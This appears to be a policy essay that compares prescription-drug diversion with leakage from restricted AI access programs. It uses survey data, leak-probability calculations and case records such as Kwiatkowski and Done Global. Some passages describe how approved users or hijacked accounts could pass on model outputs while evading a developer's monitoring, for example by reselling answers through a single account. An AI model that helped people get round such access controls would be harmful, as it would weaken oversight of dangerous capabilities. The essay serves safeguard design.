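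A government agency registers a pharmacy, and private wholesalers then compete to supply it, whereas an AI developer both approves the customer and earns money from the customer's use. Governments sometimes take part, as in the biology access program that Anthropic developed with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A developer that controls both admission and supply can respond faster than a regulator, but it may lose revenue when it turns a customer away.

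### Pills can be counted

A pharmacist who starts the week with 1,000 tablets and dispenses 600 should have 400 left. If only 350 remain, 50 are unaccounted for, even if nobody saw a theft. Drug control relies heavily on this arithmetic, from year-end inventories to Form 106. In 2023 and 2024, pharmacies reported 9,211 packaging discrepancies and 6,748 actual or suspected thefts by employees, according to Dorsey.

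A leaked AI answer leaves no such shortfall, so a developer is more likely to learn of the leak from strange account activity, a tip, or an attack traced back to the model. If the user copies an answer from an otherwise ordinary session and passes it on in person, the developer may never find out.

The signals in the suspicious-order rule are also weaker for AI, because outputs can be copied. A dealer who sells oxycodone needs new tablets for each sale, so a dishonest pharmacy that supplies him has to keep ordering. An AI user can obtain one working exploit and give it to any number of people, and the developer sees only one request, with nothing unusual about its size or frequency. Volume should be a better warning sign when someone resells a login, because the buyers keep sending requests through the same account.

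### A developer can see more and act faster

A drug wholesaler knows that a pharmacy ordered 5,000 tablets, but cannot see who took them or why. An AI developer can read its customers' requests, and OpenAI's terms let it suspend a customer at its sole discretion. AI developers should therefore be able to catch and cut off openly malicious users sooner than a wholesaler could.

Revoking access stops new requests but cannot take back answers that the user has already saved. Detecting misuse early matters more if the user needs weeks of help than if the first answer contains everything they want.

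What the developer can see also depends on what data it keeps. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions thefts of business customers' credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the retention policy hard to accept.

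Anthropic proposed storing the data in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems would search recent activity for serious misuse and stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer. The customer's staff could then review them without Anthropic employees seeing the data. Anthropic planned to phase this in from fall 2026, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had announced a similar policy a month earlier.

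This arrangement should work well against an outsider who steals a bank's login, since the bank wants to find the thief. It offers less protection if the person reviewing the warnings is the one misusing the model, or if the whole firm is dishonest. By contrast, a drug wholesaler reports a suspicious pharmacy to the DEA rather than to the pharmacy's own staff.

### One leak among many users

The harm from diverted drugs generally grows with the amount. One stolen bottle of oxycodone can kill someone, but it cannot supply a city. Some AI leaks would work the same way, for example if each extra user of a stolen login carried out additional routine computer break-ins. But a method for making a dangerous virus, or an exploit for widely used software, could cause most of its harm after a single leak. For capabilities like these, the chance that at least one user leaks matters more than the average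 number of leaks.

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly that chance rises. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, independently of everyone else. A given user then has a 99.9% chance of not leaking, and the chance that none of *n* users leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

**Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ**

At a leakage rate of 0.1% per user, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 250 users and over 99.9% with 7,500. Ten organizations that each filled the 25 places in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier would have 250 users, and a hundred that each filled the 75 places in Red Team Access would have 7,500. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, because neither company publishes one.

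The larger program would produce 7.5 leaks a year on average, 30 times as many as the smaller one. If harm grew with volume, as it does for drugs, the larger program would be about 30 times as harmful. If the first leak did all the damage, the larger program would be only about 4.5 times as harmful, because the smaller one already has a 22% chance of at least one leak. Beyond several thousand users, a leak is almost certain, so adding more users hardly changes the chance of having at least one.

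Better screening would have to be extremely effective to offset these numbers. To keep the yearly chance of any leak below 5% among 7,500 users, each user's risk would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 146,000. With 250 users, a risk of about one in 4,900 would be enough. This is a strong argument for restricting the most dangerous capabilities to small groups, but it applies only weakly to help whose harm grows gradually.

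Not every leak reaches someone with the skill and will to use it. The second row below assumes that one leak in ten does. The last row drops the assumption that users leak independently.

| Assumption | 250 users | 7,500 users |
|---|---|---|
| Each user has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking | 22% chance of at least one leak | Over 99.9% |
| As above, but only one leak in ten reaches a capable attacker | 2.5% chance of at least one such leak | 53% |
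| All users in an organization leak together, with a 0.1% chance per organization | 1% chance, with 10 organizations of 25 | 9.5%, with 100 organizations of 75 |

### What the independence assumption hides

Colleagues may share an administrator, a network or an API key, so one break-in could expose them all. In the last row of the table, each user still has a 0.1% risk. The chance of at least one leak among 7,500 users falls to 9.5%, but each leak exposes the access of 75 people at once. For the same individual risk, assuming that users' risks are independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one leak and understates how large a leak could be.

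A failure in the developer's own systems could expose every customer at once, and admitting fewer users does little to reduce that risk. The technical fault in OpenAI's verification process was a failure of this kind, although OpenAI did not disclose whether the fault let in anyone who should have failed verification.

The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same risk. Uneven risks barely change the result if the average is right, but they make the average hard to estimate from a few well-known customers. In Dorsey's figures, 16% of pharmacies nationwide reported at least one theft in 2023 or 2024, but the share ranged from 3% in Puerto Rico to 32% in Delaware. Some of this variation may come from differences in how often pharmacies notice and report thefts.

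The national figure works out to roughly 8% of pharmacies a year, about 80 times the 0.1% in the example. This suggests that 0.1% could be far too low for a whole organization, though it is not an estimate for an individual AI user, because a pharmacy has several employees and a stock of drugs that burglars can steal. At the pharmacies' rate, a group of ten organizations would have a 58% chance of at least one incident in a year.

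A program's risk also grows over time. If 250 users each kept the original 0.1% yearly risk for five years, the chance of at least one leak would reach 71%. A leak in the fifth year would do less damage if, by then, public models had caught up or defenders had fixed the flaws that the leaked model could exploit.

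## What surveys and shipment data show about where diverted drugs came from

Surveys, pharmacy records, theft reports and shipment data appear to conflict about how drugs are diverted, mostly because they count different things. Each covers a different stage of a drug's path from the factory to the person who misuses it.

### What people who misuse pain relievers report

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, surveys Americans aged 12 and over every year about their drug use. It asks people who misused a prescription pain reliever in the past year where they got the last one, and they choose one best answer from eight. About 8.0 million people had misused a pain reliever in 2024, according to SAMHSA, which excluded those whose source was unknown from these shares:

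| Source of the last pain reliever misused | Share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription from one doctor | 40.5% | ±4.2 points |
| Friend or relative, for free | 31.3% | ±3.9 |
| Drug dealer or other stranger | 7.6% | ±1.9 |
| Bought from a friend or relative | 6.9% | ±2.1 |
| Taken from a friend or relative without asking | 4.0% | ±1.6 |
| Prescriptions from more than one doctor | 2.0% | ±0.8 |
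| Stolen from a doctor's office, clinic, hospital or pharmacy | 1.3% | ±1.0 |
| Some other way | 6.4% | ±3.3 |

More than four in five people got the tablets they last used from a single doctor or from someone they knew. Only about one in 75 stole them from a healthcare provider.

SAMHSA defines misuse as any use a doctor did not direct, including taking a higher dose of one's own medicine. When asked for their main reason, 70.1% of respondents said they wanted to relieve physical pain, and 9.1% said they wanted to feel good or get high. Many people in the table's first row were therefore probably patients who took too much of their own prescribed drug, which means the tablets were never diverted to anyone else.

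In 2013 and 2014, SAMHSA used a narrower definition, counting only people who took a drug that no doctor had prescribed for them, or who took it only for the experience or feeling it caused. Under that definition, 50.5% had received their last pain reliever free from a friend or relative, and 22.1% had gotten it through a prescription from one doctor. Much of the later rise in the one-doctor share could come from the wider definition, since a patient who took extra tablets for pain would not have counted before. SAMHSA has also changed its methods, and its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns against combining the 2025 data with data from 2020 or earlier.

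The survey also misses some of the people most likely to buy from dealers. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) says it excludes homeless people outside shelters and people in jail, among others. And because each respondent gives one answer, someone who took a single leftover tablet counts as much as someone who takes ten a day. The share of misused tablets that came from each source could therefore be quite different from the share of people who named that source.

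### How many buyers were doctor shoppers

A doctor shopper gets the same kind of drug from several doctors who do not know about one another. McDonald and Carlson (2013), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by “Doctor Shoppers”*, made the first published national estimate of how common this was. They used records of 146.1 million opioid prescriptions from 76% of US retail pharmacies in 2008. The data supplier encrypted patients' names, birth dates and other details, then used the encrypted versions to link each person's purchases across pharmacies.

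McDonald and Carlson took patients who bought an opioid in the first 60 days of the year, an estimated 19 million people nationwide, and counted how many different prescribers each patient used over the next ten months. Most used none or one. But 359,000 used more than five, compared with the about 19,000 expected if all patients had belonged to one population with similar habits.

The researchers therefore assumed that the patients were a mixture of groups with different habits. Within a group, they modeled the number of prescribers with a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of events that occur independently at a steady rate. With three groups, the chance that a patient uses exactly *n* prescribers is:

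**P(n) = π₁ · λ₁ⁿe^(−λ₁)/n! + π₂ · λ₂ⁿe^(−λ₂)/n! + π₃ · λ₃ⁿe^(−λ₃)/n!**

Here each π is a group's share of patients, and each λ is its average number of prescribers. In the full model, both varied with age, sex and whether the patient ever paid cash. A model with three groups fit the data closely, and adding more groups did not improve the fit.

The most extreme group contained about 135,000 people, or 0.7% of the 19 million. On average they obtained 32 opioid prescriptions from ten prescribers. They bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions dispensed that year and 4.0% of the total weight. Their shares of oxycodone were higher, at 2.8% of prescriptions and 5.3% of the weight.

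McDonald and Carlson presumed that these patients were doctor shoppers, but they had no diagnoses to confirm it. They could estimate how many patients belonged to the extreme group, but could not reliably identify them. For example, among the 437 insured women born in 1972 who used exactly seven prescribers, the model gave each a 47% chance of belonging, which implies that about 205 of them did.

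The results of studies that instead set a fixed cutoff depend heavily on the cutoff they choose. McDonald and Carlson cite figures from Massachusetts for 2006, where 1.6% of patients receiving Schedule II opioids used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies, and bought 7.7% of the prescriptions. With a cutoff of five prescribers and five pharmacies, the figures fell to 0.2% of patients and 1.5% of prescriptions. In California, patients who met a looser definition based on a single 30-day period accounted for 12.8% of opioid prescriptions.

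McDonald and Carlson call their estimate an approximate upper bound, because ordinary referrals between doctors can make an honest patient look suspicious. They also undercount in some ways, because they could not link purchases made under false names and their data left out drugs that pain clinics dispensed directly.

Even doctor shoppers may rely heavily on one doctor. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites an analysis of California's prescription database for 2008 to 2015, in which doctor shoppers got 40% of their opioids, adjusted for strength, from their main provider and 9% from doctors they used only once. A database that reveals brief visits to many doctors would therefore help, but much of the supply came through what may have looked like a normal doctor-patient relationship.

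### What registrants reported as stolen or lost

In a 2005 paper, Joranson and Gilson, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, analyzed the theft and loss reports that registrants filed on Form 106 from 2000 to 2003. They had complete data for 22 eastern states with 53% of the US population. Drug Policy Facts' *Theft of Pharmaceuticals* reproduces their totals of 12,894 incidents and almost 28 million dosage units (such as tablets) across all controlled substances. Pharmacies accounted for 89.3% of the incidents.

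Oxycodone made up about 4.4 million of the missing units, more than twice the total for the other five opioids in the analysis. The average incident involved roughly 2,200 units, counting all drugs. One theft can therefore supply many people, which helps explain why so few survey respondents had stolen drugs themselves. If an employee stole 2,000 tablets and sold them to 100 people, the survey could record 100 purchases from a dealer or friend and at most one theft.

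Thefts still look small beside the amounts that presumed doctor shoppers bought. If every missing oxycodone unit had been a strong 80-milligram tablet, and the other states had lost drugs at the same rate per person, the national loss would have been about 167 kilograms a year. The presumed doctor shoppers bought about 2,424 kilograms of oxycodone in 2008, more than 14 times as much. Sales rose between the two periods, which explains part of the gap. Registrants also do not notice or report every theft, but unreported thefts would have to be very large to explain the rest.

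The reports also leave out doctors who knowingly write prescriptions for dealers, a major form of insider leakage. A pharmacist who steals tablets leaves the pharmacy's stock short, but the pharmacy records tablets dispensed on these prescriptions as sales, so its stock matches its records.

### What shipment records add

Shipment records show how much of a drug each type of dispenser received. In DEA figures for 2008 that McDonald and Carlson cite, retail pharmacies dispensed 86% of opioids by weight. Hospitals dispensed 7.3%, addiction treatment facilities 5.7%, and practitioners who supplied drugs directly less than 1%. Most of the supply that could be diverted therefore passed through retail pharmacies.

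Between 1997 and 2011, the amount of oxycodone that retail pharmacies sold rose by 1,259%, while the population rose by 16%. Emergency visits and treatment admissions for opioid misuse rose about tenfold between 1995 and 2011. The parallel rise does not prove that sales caused the misuse. But a larger lawful supply leaves more tablets in medicine cabinets for relatives to take or share, even if the proportion of dishonest registrants stays the same.

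ARCOS, the DEA's transaction database, can also be used to rank individual pharmacies. Lawsuits against drug companies made several years of its records public, and these show that deliveries were heavily concentrated in a minority of pharmacies. Concentration also has innocent causes, since a large store beside a cancer hospital will buy more opioids than a small suburban shop.

Shipments per resident are more informative than total volume. A pharmacy that received a million tablets a year in a town of 40,000 people would rank higher by volume than one that received 400,000 in a town of 3,000. But the first would receive 25 tablets per resident and the second 133, which is much harder to explain. Shipments to some small West Virginia towns drew attention for this reason. Even so, the per-resident figure doesn't establish who took the tablets, because patients may travel a long way to a pharmacy.

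Prescribing was also concentrated in the Israeli study, where a small minority of physicians and of patients accounted for most opioid prescriptions over a decade. The researchers thought some of those patients were doctor shopping, but people with severe long-term pain need far more opioids than someone recovering from an operation.

### Why the sources seem to disagree

Police and regulators have described a different pattern from the one in the household survey. An NFLIS report on forensic data from 2001 to 2005 named doctor shopping and illegal sales by registrants as the most common methods of diversion. NFLIS is the DEA's system for collecting drug test results from crime laboratories. In the 2024 survey, only 2.0% of people had used prescriptions from more than one doctor. Investigators have good reason to pursue a doctor who sells thousands of prescriptions, but almost none to pursue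 someone who gives a relative two tablets.

| Source | What it counts | Main result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey | Each person's last source | 42.3% got the drug from a friend or relative, 40.5% from one doctor | Where the friend or dealer got it, and how much people took |
| Pharmacy records | Each patient's purchases | Presumed doctor shoppers bought 4.0% of opioids by weight | What patients did with the drugs |
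| Theft and loss reports | Stock that registrants report missing | Almost 28 million units in 22 states over four years | Unnoticed thefts and corrupt prescribing |
| Shipment records | Deliveries to registrants | Deliveries concentrated in a minority of pharmacies | Whether anyone misused the drugs |

The same bottle of oxycodone can be recorded differently in each data source. Suppose a doctor prescribes 30 tablets after an operation, and the patient takes 20 and gives 10 to his sister. The shipment records list all 30 as a normal delivery, the pharmacy records list one patient with one prescriber, and nobody files a theft report. If the sister takes the survey, she is counted as someone who got a pain reliever free from a relative.

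The percentages also have different denominators. The 4.0% that presumed doctor shoppers bought is a share of all opioids dispensed, most of which patients presumably took as directed. If people misused 10% of the total supply, and doctor shoppers misused everything they bought, doctor shoppers would account for 40% of misuse by weight. Pharmacy records can't show the actual share because they don't track what happens to the drugs after the sale.

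The same problem affects the DEA's estimates. Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly* gives the agency's estimated diversion rate for oxycodone in 2026 as 0.69%. In SAMHSA's 2024 survey, 9.7% of people who used oxycodone had misused it at least once that year. Both figures could be right, since a person who takes one extra tablet has misused the drug but diverted almost none of the supply. But the DEA looks for warning signs in prescription records, which don't show when a patient shares tablets at home.

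Some researchers have looked for diversion inside families, where the survey suggests much of it happens. *Assessment of Prescriber and Pharmacy Shopping Among the Family Members of Patients* covered 554,417 privately insured patients who filled opioid prescriptions in 2016. In 0.6% of fills, at least one of the patient's relatives met the criteria for shopping among prescribers and pharmacies. For most of those fills, the patient did not meet the criteria, so checking only the patient's history would have revealed nothing unusual. The study measured an opportunity for diversion and did not observe diversion itself. The 0.6% figure is probably too low because the data omitted prescriptions paid for in cash.

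### How far the drug evidence applies to AI access

The drug data are a reason to doubt that better admission checks alone would stop most leakage. At least 31.3% of people in the 2024 survey got their last pain reliever free from someone they knew. In earlier rounds, 18- to 25-year-olds also reported where the friend or relative had obtained the opioids, and 68.8% named a single physician. A stricter check on that physician's license would usually not have prevented the leak, because a genuine doctor had prescribed the drug to a patient, who then passed it on.

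The evidence does not show exactly how much leakage admission checks cannot prevent. The survey answer "one doctor" could refer to a careful surgeon or to a corrupt prescriber who should never have kept a registration. A dealer's tablets could come from a burglary, a dishonest pharmacist or a patient selling a lawful prescription. Researchers would have to trace the drugs back past the last hand-over to classify these cases properly.

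For AI, sharing prescribed tablets most closely matches an honest user passing on output, for example by running a prompt for a colleague who has no access. Overusing a prescription corresponds to an approved user going beyond the permitted scope, perhaps by testing a system without checking who owns it. Doctor shopping resembles spreading a task across several developers' models, and buying from a dealer resembles buying a resold login.

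Rules on use after approval address these routes more directly than admission checks do. Anthropic requires security firms to review finished work before clients receive it. This might stop someone from carelessly forwarding an exploit, but it depends on the reviewer recognizing what an outsider could do with the exploit.

Casual sharing could be more or less common with AI than with drugs, depending on the workplace, so the survey percentages should not be applied to AI. Few penetration testers have a relative who wants an exploit, whereas pain is common enough that many patients know a family member who wants their leftover tablets. But security workers share code as a normal part of their job, which could make casual sharing more common.

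The most common route would not necessarily be the most harmful either. Most people in the survey were treating their own pain, and their misuse mainly endangered themselves. With AI, a route that accounts for 1% of leaks could do enough harm to deserve most of a developer's security budget.

### What it would take to measure AI leakage

Developers could begin by publishing their own version of the Form 106 data, with a shared definition of an incident and a separate count for each route. Each report should also include the dates when the leak began and when someone found it.

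An anonymous survey could detect some of the leaks that developers miss. It would have to include people without approval, since they receive the leaked output, and ask how they last obtained restricted help. It should separate people who used a tool on their own systems from people who attacked someone else's, because a single "misuse" category like SAMHSA's would combine them.

The survey would also have to be large. Suppose 75 of 7,500 approved users (1%) passed on restricted output in a year. A random sample of one in ten users would include only seven or eight of them, too few to compare routes. Even SAMHSA's national survey has a margin of error of about one percentage point on the 1.3% who stole from a healthcare provider. Serious criminals would have little reason to answer honestly, or at all.

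Researchers would need linked records from more than one developer to find people who spread a task across several models. Records can be linked without giving researchers anyone's name. The supplier of the pharmacy data matched encrypted details before McDonald and Carlson received the records, and AI developers could match verified customers in a similar way. The results would have the same weakness as the Massachusetts figures, though, because many honest security workers use several models and the number of suspects would depend on the cutoff.

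None of these methods would reliably detect an exploit that an approved user copied into an email. To find one, investigators would have to start with an attack, recover the code and search logs for the session that produced it. The developer or the customer would need to have kept those logs, and under zero data retention the developer would have no copy. Attackers can also alter code before using it, so a failed search would not prove that the code came from somewhere else.

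## What case records show about insiders and misused credentials

Court files and outbreak investigations reconstruct what happened, so they often identify the person who first let a drug out of the authorized channel, which surveys and shipment totals rarely do. Most of the cases below depended on a genuine credential, and in several, colleagues, relatives or pharmacists grew suspicious long before the authorities acted.

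### How David Kwiatkowski kept finding hospital jobs

David Kwiatkowski was a radiographer in cardiac catheterization laboratories, where doctors thread a thin tube into a patient's heart and patients often receive fentanyl, a powerful opioid. He had hepatitis C, a liver infection that spreads through blood. According to New Hampshire Public Radio, he admitted that for nearly a decade he routinely stole syringes of painkillers, injected himself and reused the needles on patients. The network reports 45 infected patients, while WBUR's *N.H. Hospital Worker Gets 39 Years In Hepatitis Case* (2013) reports 46.

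His professional certificate was valid from July 2003 until July 2012, when the national registry revoked it because of the criminal charges. It never entitled him to handle narcotics, and Maryland, where he worked at four hospitals, expressly bars radiographers from giving them. But the certificate gave him access to rooms where nurses briefly left drugs unattended. Inspectors later asked staff at Exeter Hospital in New Hampshire, his last employer, to prepare for a procedure while they watched, and a nurse left medication unguarded while putting on a lead apron.

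Starting in 2007, Kwiatkowski worked as a "traveling" technician, finding jobs in several states through placement agencies, according to DEA's *Former Employee Of Exeter Hospital Sentenced*. The Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Public Health Vulnerability Review* (2013) describes what employers learned during that time.

| Date | What an employer learned | Where he went next |
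|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | A Michigan hospital suspended him while it looked into suspected diversion, and he quit | Another Michigan hospital, the following month |
| May 2008 | A Pittsburgh hospital dismissed him after a co-worker allegedly saw him hide a fentanyl syringe in his clothes | A Baltimore hospital, in June |
| February 2009 | A Maryland hospital dismissed him for forging timesheets, after an anonymous tip | An Arizona hospital, in March |
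| April 2010 | Another Arizona hospital dismissed him after a co-worker found him unresponsive near a syringe labeled fentanyl | A Philadelphia hospital, then a Kansas hospital in May |
| Late 2010 | The Kansas laboratory manager wrote that his main problem was integrity | A Georgia hospital in October, then Exeter in April 2011 |

By March 2013 investigators had linked 43 infections to him: five in Maryland, six in Kansas and 32 at Exeter. All 43 patients were at hospitals that took him on after Pittsburgh dismissed him, and 38 were at hospitals that took him on after the Arizona incident. If those hospitals had received a warning and acted on it, they could have prevented most of the known harm.

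### Why the warnings did not reach the next employer

Hospital administrators told the Maryland reviewers that they usually confirm only a former employee's dates of employment, because they fear being sued for defamation. State law protected employers who gave honest bad references in good faith, but nobody the reviewers interviewed knew about this protection. One manager had told colleagues that Kwiatkowski was going through waste containers for narcotics, then described him to a staffing agency as "very professional".

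Even a bad reference did not always stop a placement. After the Arizona incident, the agency SpringBoard told a second agency, Medical Solutions, that it would not rehire him. A placement specialist there forwarded the warning to a superior, who approved the placement 35 minutes later. The agency's records contain no sign that anyone told the Kansas hospital. Hospitals pay agencies only for successful placements, so Medical Solutions would have lost its fee by turning him away.

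The licensing checks relied on Kwiatkowski's own answers. Maryland's Board of Physicians asked applicants whether a healthcare employer had ever disciplined or dismissed them. Its policy required staff to contact an employer only if the applicant named it in a "yes" answer. Kwiatkowski answered "no" in 2008 and again in June 2009, four months after his latest dismissal. Staff typically spent about 20 minutes on a radiographer's application.

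SpringBoard also reported the Arizona incident to that state's licensing authority and to the national registry. Arizona started investigating immediately, and Kwiatkowski surrendered his license. The registry didn't ask for Arizona's evidence. In January 2011 it decided to take no action, apparently relying on a letter in which he called the allegations "somewhat true" and claimed he still held his Arizona license. He started at Exeter three months later.

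The registry later argued that it had lacked first-hand evidence. That concern is reasonable in general, since an unproven accusation can end an innocent person's career. But Arizona held a co-worker's written account and Kwiatkowski's own letter giving up his license, and the registry only had to request them.

The drug system's theft reports did not help either. No Maryland hospital reported a "significant loss" to the DEA during his time there, partly because hospitals had no standard definition of the term. Local DEA officials told the reviewers that they had to concentrate on larger thefts. National counts like the ones Joranson and Gilson analyzed would therefore miss some of the most harmful diversion on record, which involved small amounts of drugs and caused harm mostly through contaminated needles.

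By 2013 all four Maryland hospitals had put automated dispensing machines in each procedure room. The reviewers also recommended licensing the staffing agencies, running criminal background checks and letting a federal database accept reports about dismissed radiographers. Similar gaps remained elsewhere. In *Worker Shortage, Pandemic Make Drug Diversion Easier*, Evans describes an emergency nurse police arrested in Florida in September 2022 for diverting hospital drugs. She was already out on bond over similar charges from another hospital 30 minutes away.

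### When patients' infections reveal the theft

Disease investigators caught Kwiatkowski because they looked for a common source of infection, a search that did not depend on the hospital's drug records. Schaefer and Perz, of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed similar cases in *Outbreaks of Infections Associated With Drug Diversion by US Health Care Personnel* (2014). They found six outbreaks between 2000 and 2013, all in hospitals, involving three technicians and three nurses. Four of the outbreaks infected 84 patients with hepatitis C, and the other two gave 34 patients bacterial bloodstream infections.

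The Maryland Department of Health and Mental Hygiene also describes such an investigation at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. Several patients had hepatitis C without any of the usual risk factors, and all of them had undergone similar procedures and received fentanyl. Investigators compared patient records, staff schedules and dispensing logs, then tested 21 employees for hepatitis C. The only one who tested positive, who had worked in the laboratory from 2006 to 2010, admitted stealing the drug.

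Authorities usually respond to misuse by removing the person's credential after the harm has occurred. *Hepatitis C Virus Potentially Transmitted by Opioid Drug Diversion from a Nurse* reports that the Washington State nursing commission suspended a nurse's license after a hepatitis C outbreak in an emergency department in the state in 2017 and 2018. At the time of the analysis, 33 patients who had received injections from the nurse had still not been tested.

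Patient infections are an unreliable sign that staff are stealing drugs. *Risk of hepatitis C transmission by healthcare workers*, a systematic review, covers six studies of hepatitis C spread through such theft. Of the 41,398 patients tested, 389 (0.94%) were infected. Even a thief who carries the virus may therefore infect few patients, and stealing tablets to swallow at home doesn't infect anyone.

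### Software that searches dispensing records

Hospitals can also look for theft in their own data. *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics* (Knight, May and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of software that combines records from dispensing machines, patient charts, wholesalers and staff time clocks. The software looks for inconsistencies, such as a dose that a nurse removed but never recorded giving, or drugs that a nurse removed while off duty.

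The researchers trained the model to give each movement of a drug a risk score. On a test sample, it was 96.3% accurate at telling high-risk movements from low-risk ones. It caught 96.6% of the high-risk movements (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 95.9% of the low-risk ones (its specificity). But the researchers had used their own rule to label movements as high-risk, counting those at or above the 98th percentile. These percentages therefore measure how well the model reproduced that rule, and give little indication of how often a flagged nurse was stealing.

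A second test used 27.9 million drug movements by about 20,800 clinicians at ten hospitals. The hospitals had already caught 22 nurses diverting drugs, but the researchers did not know who they were. The software flagged all 22 before the hospitals had begun to suspect them, by a median of 74 days and a mean of 160 (range 7 to 579).

These lead times are less impressive than they look, because the test counted a single high-risk movement as detection. If the software flagged about 2% of movements, it raised more than 550,000 flags, or about 27 per clinician. Random flags at that rate would almost certainly have hit all 22 nurses too, usually within about the first month of data. In four of the nine cases from Piedmont Healthcare, the earliest alert did fall in the first month. The lead time may therefore partly reflect how much earlier data the researchers loaded. The test also doesn't establish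 when each nurse began stealing, so an early alert could have come before the theft.

Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet measured how often the software raised false alarms in real use. Two of them worked for Invistics, which sells the software. The evidence that the software helps with investigations is better. Users reported that the time needed to check one clinician's records fell from 4–20 hours to 10–30 minutes. Two of the health systems also found several cases of diversion through early testing.

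An AI developer would struggle to copy this approach using only its own logs. The hospital software can match a dose that left the machine to the patient who should have received it. A developer can see that a tester asked for an exploit, but the record of a client's permission to attack a particular system is usually in the customer's files.

### Clinics that relied on doctors' registrations

In the hospital cases, staff stole from employers who wanted to stop them. At a pill mill, a clinic that supplies opioids with little or no medical justification, the employer organizes the diversion.

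American Pain in South Florida was one of the best-known pill mills. Christopher George and his twin brother Jeffrey, neither of them a doctor, ran the group of pain clinics from 2008 until federal agents raided them in March 2010. They hired doctors who had the licenses and DEA registrations the business needed. Many customers drove in from Kentucky, Tennessee and other states. Prosecutors estimated that the organization distributed about 20 million oxycodone pills in roughly two years. Florida later barred most doctors from dispensing such drugs themselves, as part of a wider crackdown.

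Even with this volume, intent was hard to prove in court. Several of the clinics' doctors pleaded guilty, but two went to trial in 2013. The jury acquitted both of causing patients' deaths through illegal prescribing but convicted them of conspiring to launder money. Doctors may lawfully prescribe large amounts of oxycodone to patients in severe pain, so prosecutors had to prove that the doctors knew they were not practicing medicine.

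Done Global, a California telehealth company, used a similar model online. It charged patients a monthly fee and arranged prescriptions for Adderall, a Schedule II stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) describes a scheme that unlawfully distributed more than 37 million pills. The company capped first appointments at half the usual length and then refilled prescriptions automatically. Some clinicians earned up to $60,000 a month for signing a prescription every 30 seconds, and some kept authorizing refills after patients had died.

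A pharmacy can't dispense a Schedule II drug without a registered prescriber's signature, so the scheme depended on people whose credentials would pass a check. David Brody, the clinical president, personally prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 members without evaluating the members or looking at any records. That is about 60 pills per member, an unremarkable quantity for one patient. A reviewer would have noticed the problem only by looking at all his prescriptions together, or at how quickly he signed them.

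Clinical leaders warned Done's executives about the legal consequences, and three mothers testified that they had tried to stop the company from prescribing to their children. By 2022, journalists were asking questions and national pharmacy chains had begun to block Done's prescriptions. The founder, Ruthia He, responded by creating another company to get around the blocks.

A jury convicted He and Brody in November 2025. On July 7, 2026, a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. In a separate case, a federal grand jury indicted Done Global and an affiliated Florida practice in December 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme*. The alleged scheme involved more than 40 million pills of Adderall and other stimulants.

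### Prescriptions in other doctors' names

Some people obtain drugs by using a prescriber's credential without the prescriber's knowledge. A prescriber's registration number is hard to keep secret because pharmacies, insurers and office staff all handle it. Federal identity-proofing rules are meant to stop anyone from prescribing electronically with the number alone, but in recent cases criminals have still gained control of accounts in doctors' names.

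Benjamin Washington led a group that used the stolen identities of real physicians to open new accounts. The group submitted at least 5,600 fraudulent prescriptions for oxycodone, codeine syrup and other drugs, according to the Justice Department, and Washington received a sentence of more than five years. Becker's ASC's *Maryland man pleads guilty in physician identity fraud scheme* reports that the scheme ran from September 2020 to May 2023 and involved dozens of physicians. Because the prescriptions were spread across so many names, no single doctor needed to look like a heavy prescriber. The doctors were also unlikely to notice activity in accounts they did not know existed.

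Devin Magarian, of Florida, took over doctors' existing accounts. He pleaded guilty on November 23, 2026 to a 15-month scheme (Mullarkey 2026, *Florida man pleads guilty in prescription oxycodone scheme that victimized Nassau doctors*). DEA's *FL Man Who Allegedly Commandeered E-Prescribing Privileges of Doctors Charged* describes the earlier state allegations, including that he advertised upcoming batches of prescriptions to customers online and sent associates to collect the drugs. It alleges tens of thousands of prescriptions, while a federal indictment announced by the Justice Department, which appears to cover the same scheme, alleges thousands.

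According to this description, Magarian kept control of the accounts and sold what they produced, so his customers never handled a doctor's login. Someone who stole an AI account could do the same by running prompts for paying customers and sending them the answers. A developer that looked only for logins from many different places could miss this, because all the requests might come from one seller.

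In a Minnesota case, the Justice Department alleges that three men got into doctors' accounts in a registration system, then used the doctors' names to order controlled drugs from wholesalers. A wholesaler that looked up one of these registrations would have found a genuine doctor. A central register makes checks easier for every supplier, but a criminal who gets into it can mislead all of them. The equivalent weak point in an AI access program is the account administrators use to approve users.

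### Case records contain only the diversion that someone caught

The cases differ in how long the diversion lasted and how it ended.

| Case | Credential | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwiatkowski | Valid certificate that did not cover narcotics | Nearly ten years | Co-workers and managers, then outbreak investigators |
| American Pain | Doctors' own registrations | About two years | Federal investigators |
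| Done Global | Clinicians' own credentials | Several years | Staff and families, then journalists and pharmacies |
| Washington | Fraudulent accounts in real doctors' names | 32 months | Criminal investigators |
| Magarian | Genuine accounts under someone else's control | 15 months | Criminal investigators |

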